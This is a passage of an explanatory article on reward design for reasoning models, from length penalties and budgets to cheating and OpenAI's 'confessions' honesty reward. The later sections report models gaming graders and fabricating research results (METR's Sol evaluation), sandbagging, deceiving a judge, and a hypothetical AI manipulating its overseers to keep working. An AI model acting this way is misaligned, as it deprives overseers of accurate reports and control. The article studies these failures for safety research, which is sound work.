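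One solution is to reward brevity only in right answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that this gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than rewarding brevity in all answers. Wu and colleagues also apply their length term only to right answers, and they leave out the division by σ. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies the full penalty to wrong answers, but only when an answer gets close to the maximum length, so a model can still think for a long time without penalty.

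### Budgets in the prompt

Instead of one charge for every problem, the user can set a length for each. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each problem, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a small model with the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, n* is the requested length, n is the actual length, and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and a right answer that misses it by more than about 3,300 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

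The resulting model, L1-Exact, missed the requested length by an average of about 3 percent on mathematics. The fixed reward rule produces one number per answer, but it can induce many different lengths because the prompt is part of the model's state. The user now chooses how long the model works, and has to guess how hard the problem is. L1-Exact uses the same budget on every problem, even if it could have finished sooner.

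Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the requested length as a limit and gets more reward for right answers the further they stay below it. With short budgets, it solved 78.3 percent of problems in MATH, a standard test set, using 541 tokens on average. On AIME, a much harder competition, it solved 11.9 percent using 858. The ordinary model they started from solved 73.4 percent on MATH and 7.7 percent on AIME with about the same numbers of tokens.

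The method has spread to larger systems. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of these rewards and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. *e1* (2025) replaces the token count with a relative effort setting, so the user doesn't have to know how many tokens a problem needs. At the highest setting, a small model used only about 20 percent of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

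### Charges that depend on difficulty

Xiang and colleagues let the model choose how long to spend on a problem and adjust the penalty for length. Their adaptive length penalty (ALP) multiplies a small penalty per token by the share of correct answers in the group. With 16 answers, the penalty per token on a problem the model always solves is 16 times the penalty on one it never solves. The rule doesn't change during training, but the reward for one answer depends on how many of the others are correct.

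After training with ALP, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights went from 81 to 80 percent on MATH-500, an easier set, and its average answer length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646. On AIME, accuracy rose from 22 to 24 percent and length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254. The AIME comparison favors ALP, because the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and the original model must often have reached that limit before finishing.

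Xiang and colleagues also measured the ratio of tokens used on hard problems to tokens used on easy ones. It was 5.35 for ALP, 4.57 for a model trained with a fixed penalty on right answers only, 2.41 for the original model and 1.01 for L1-Exact. A penalty on right answers only adapts to difficulty automatically, because a model that rarely solves a problem is rarely penalized on it. The models had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that restricting the penalty to right answers may matter more than scaling it.

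Two methods from 2026 sometimes reward length. Wu and colleagues reduce the reward for longer right answers when the model solves more than 75 percent of its attempts, and increase it when the model solves fewer than 25 percent. CARE, a method by He and colleagues, sorts the group by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves, rather than assuming that hard problems need more tokens. It penalizes length if the shorter half is more accurate, rewards length if the longer half is, and leaves the reward independent of length if they are equally accurate.

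The table gives results for models with 4 billion weights. Accuracy isn't comparable between the two experiments because they started from different versions of the model.

| Experiment | Reward during training | Easier problems | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Correctness only | 90.9%, 722 tokens | 19.6%, 9,391 tokens |
| | Standard length penalty | 91.3%, 405 tokens | 17.5%, 6,298 tokens |
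| | Smaller penalty on harder problems | 92.0%, 289 tokens | 17.9%, 6,315 tokens |
| | CODA | 90.5%, 168 tokens | 20.8%, 8,650 tokens |
| He and colleagues | Correctness only | 91.5%, 2,962 tokens | 52.6%, 8,657 tokens |
| | ALP | 90.6%, 2,547 tokens | 50.4%, 8,231 tokens |
| | CARE | 92.4%, 2,618 tokens | 55.6%, 7,817 tokens |

The first experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for the easier problems, along with AIME problems from 2025. The second uses MATH-500 for the easier problems, along with AIME problems from 2026.

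On easy problems, models can use far fewer tokens without becoming less accurate. CODA used 77 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K than training for correctness alone, with almost no change in accuracy. On the harder AIME problems, it used only 8 percent fewer. The standard penalty reduced token use on AIME by about a third, but accuracy fell by two percentage points.

Differences in accuracy on AIME are hard to interpret because each year's competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. CARE's lead over training for correctness alone is less than one problem. In a model twice the size, CARE solved more of the 2026 problems (58.9 percent against 56.5) but fewer of the 2025 problems (53.9 percent against 55.4). Still, it had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens at all three model sizes that He and colleagues tried. There is good evidence that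 models can write less without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence that such rewards make them better at hard problems.

Even a reward for correctness alone can shorten answers. In He and colleagues' experiment, training with such a reward reduced the model's token use on MATH-500 from 4,834 to 2,962 per problem. This is probably because training cut off any response that reached 6,144 tokens, and a response cut off before the model answered earned no reward. The limit therefore also penalizes length, although it isn't in the reward formula.

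An informative reward also doesn't guarantee a large reduction in thinking tokens. According to *The Halt Vector*, a single length budget would have left about 52 percent of the paper's 3,000 problems without any useful signal, compared with about 1 percent for budgets based on the lengths of each problem's right answers. But after training, the best version with separate budgets wrote only 4.5 percent fewer thinking tokens on a competition test, while a simple penalty reduced them by 5.9 percent.

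### Whether hard problems need longer answers

Wu et al. motivate their method by assuming that extra tokens help at least as much on harder problems. But when He et al. collected 64 answers to each problem, answer length made little difference on problems the model nearly always solved or solved at most a quarter of the time. Length mattered mainly on the problems in between, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers.

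*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that models write less on the hardest problems than on moderately hard ones. It treats this as overconfidence and trains models to write more on problems they usually fail. He and colleagues' result suggests that writing more wouldn't help much at the model's current level of skill. But He and colleagues didn't assign the lengths, so an answer may be long because the model got stuck, in which case more tokens might have helped the same model on another attempt. Their comparison also can't show what long attempts contribute to learning, which is the reason to practise something one does badly.

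Simple rewards based on answer length can also have the wrong effect over time. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for brevity, its answers first got shorter, then longer again, mostly because wrong answers grew. They suspect the model was losing the ability to complete valid solutions. Rewarding length made answers longer, but the extra text became more repetitive later in training.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a model generates queries, a short answer may mean that the user's intention was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without considering the user. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model dropped its reasoning faster than it learned to produce good queries without it. The report concludes that brevity has value only if the query is still good.

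### Passing the check instead of doing the task

All these rewards depend on a check that recognises right answers. Recognising them is easy when the answer is a number in mathematics. When the answer is a computer program or a piece of research, satisfying the check may be easier than doing the work. In the terms of multitask theory, these are two tasks, and the check measures only the first.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden strategies to raise its score. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

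| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own report on the model.

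*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, an OpenAI post by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives an example of how training could encourage cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, and an attempt to trick the grader has a 50 percent chance. A model rewarded only for passing does better by cheating. If cheating also takes fewer tokens, a penalty for length increases its advantage.

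Group-relative scoring could make matters worse. If 15 honest attempts at a problem fail and one dishonest attempt passes, the dishonest one gets a very high score of 3.87. Dynamic sampling would keep that problem in training because its answers no longer all have the same reward. So the encouragement to cheat may be strongest on the problems the model can't yet solve honestly. METR tested the finished version of Sol, so its measurements don't show whether this happened during training.

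If a designer also penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model could learn to cheat without writing about it. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the reasoning, because this reduces the pressure to conceal intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and would worry more about later models that showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

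### A separate reward for honest reports

Byrnes's third case in *Reward Is Not Enough* is a future AI system trying to invent a better solar panel. One part looks for designs, and another chooses what to say to the people in charge. If both parts learn from the same reward, and the system ends up caring too much about the solar panel, it may choose its words to manipulate people into letting it continue. Byrnes proposes giving the part that chooses words a separate reward, based only on clear and honest communication.

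He accepts that one reward would be enough if designers could give a system exactly the motives they wanted, because the system would then build the panel to help people and would have no reason to mislead them. But he expects motives to be at least slightly wrong, especially during training. He also says that he has no specific plan, and that the parts of such a system might try to trick each other. He thinks the most dangerous time would be after the planning part becomes able to undermine the honest part and before it wants to leave the honest part alone.

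In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method called "confessions" that is close to this proposal. After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a report. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether the model followed each one, and any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that reports its cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

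The judge can make mistakes, and the model might learn to deceive it, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward. If a false report fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time, which is likely when the model can point to what it did wrong. Checking one specific admission is also easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

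The researchers tested this by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences with given numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge, which became worse at recognising answers that broke the rules. The confessions became more accurate throughout training, and by the end nearly 100 percent of them were correct. The researchers didn't run the same training without the confession reward, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement that reward caused.

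Barak and colleagues later analysed kinds of misbehaviour that didn't appear in training. They found that training made the model more likely to connect its misbehaviour to an instruction it had broken. Before training, it was more likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved. Results became worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In most of these failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models with high scores.

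These gains may not come from greater honesty. The OpenAI researchers looked for reports that deliberately left out misbehaviour and found none before or after confession training, so the training may mainly have made the reports more thorough. Most of the wrong reports came from confusion. In a small reproduction with an open model of 8 billion weights, telling models without confession training to number every word before reporting removed most of the errors on the word-counting task. The trained model's confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a demanding reviewer, but when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, only about 3 percent of its reports on failed answers were honest.

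A confession also comes after the misbehaviour and covers only what the model was asked to report. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program the confession, the model's written reasoning, or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, although confessions helped in some. The researchers see the two as complementary, partly because confessions may remain useful if future models no longer reason in readable text.

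### Whether shared weights undo the separation

Byrnes assumed that planning and speaking happen in different parts of the system. OpenAI's method separates the rewards, but the same network writes the answer and the confession. The modular agents in the earlier simulations had a separate network for each need.

Using the same weights for the answer and the confession doesn't by itself create an incentive to lie in the confession. The text already written is part of the model's state, so a single policy can cheat in the answer and then admit it in the confession. The training program must also make each reward train only the part it scores. If the confession's reward also trained the answer, the model might learn to give answers that are easy to report on, for example by attempting less.

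Training a model on its answers can change its confessions, and vice versa, because the same weights produce both. A model that becomes better at deceiving the judge of its answers may also become more deceptive in its confessions, even though no reward encourages this. Rewarding honest confessions could likewise make the answers more honest.

In OpenAI's word-counting experiment, the separation held, since the confessions became more accurate even as the answers misled the judge more often. Researchers at Anthropic got a less encouraging result with a specially marked block of text in which they trained models only to be honest. They tried several ways of making the block distinct from the rest of the output, including a different writing style, but none worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking for a report in the block. Models that had learned to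 lie about a fact in their ordinary answers also lied about it in the block.

OpenAI's model learned to deceive on its own during training, whereas Anthropic's researchers trained or prompted their models to lie. This might explain the different results, but so might model size or the amount of training. To isolate the effect of shared weights, an experimenter could train a model whose answers earn reward by deceiving the judge, then apply an honesty reward in three ways: to reports from the same weights, to reports from a separate copy, and to the answers themselves. If reports from the copy were more honest than reports from the shared weights, sharing weights would be weakening the separation.

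Separate weights would have a drawback, however. When the model writes a confession, it can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. A separate reporter would need some other access to that activity, or it would have to judge the answer without it.

Byrnes proposed an honesty reward for everything the system says to people, so even a perfectly honest confession would do only part of what he wanted. OpenAI's model still receives the task reward for its answer, which is usually the part the user reads and acts on.
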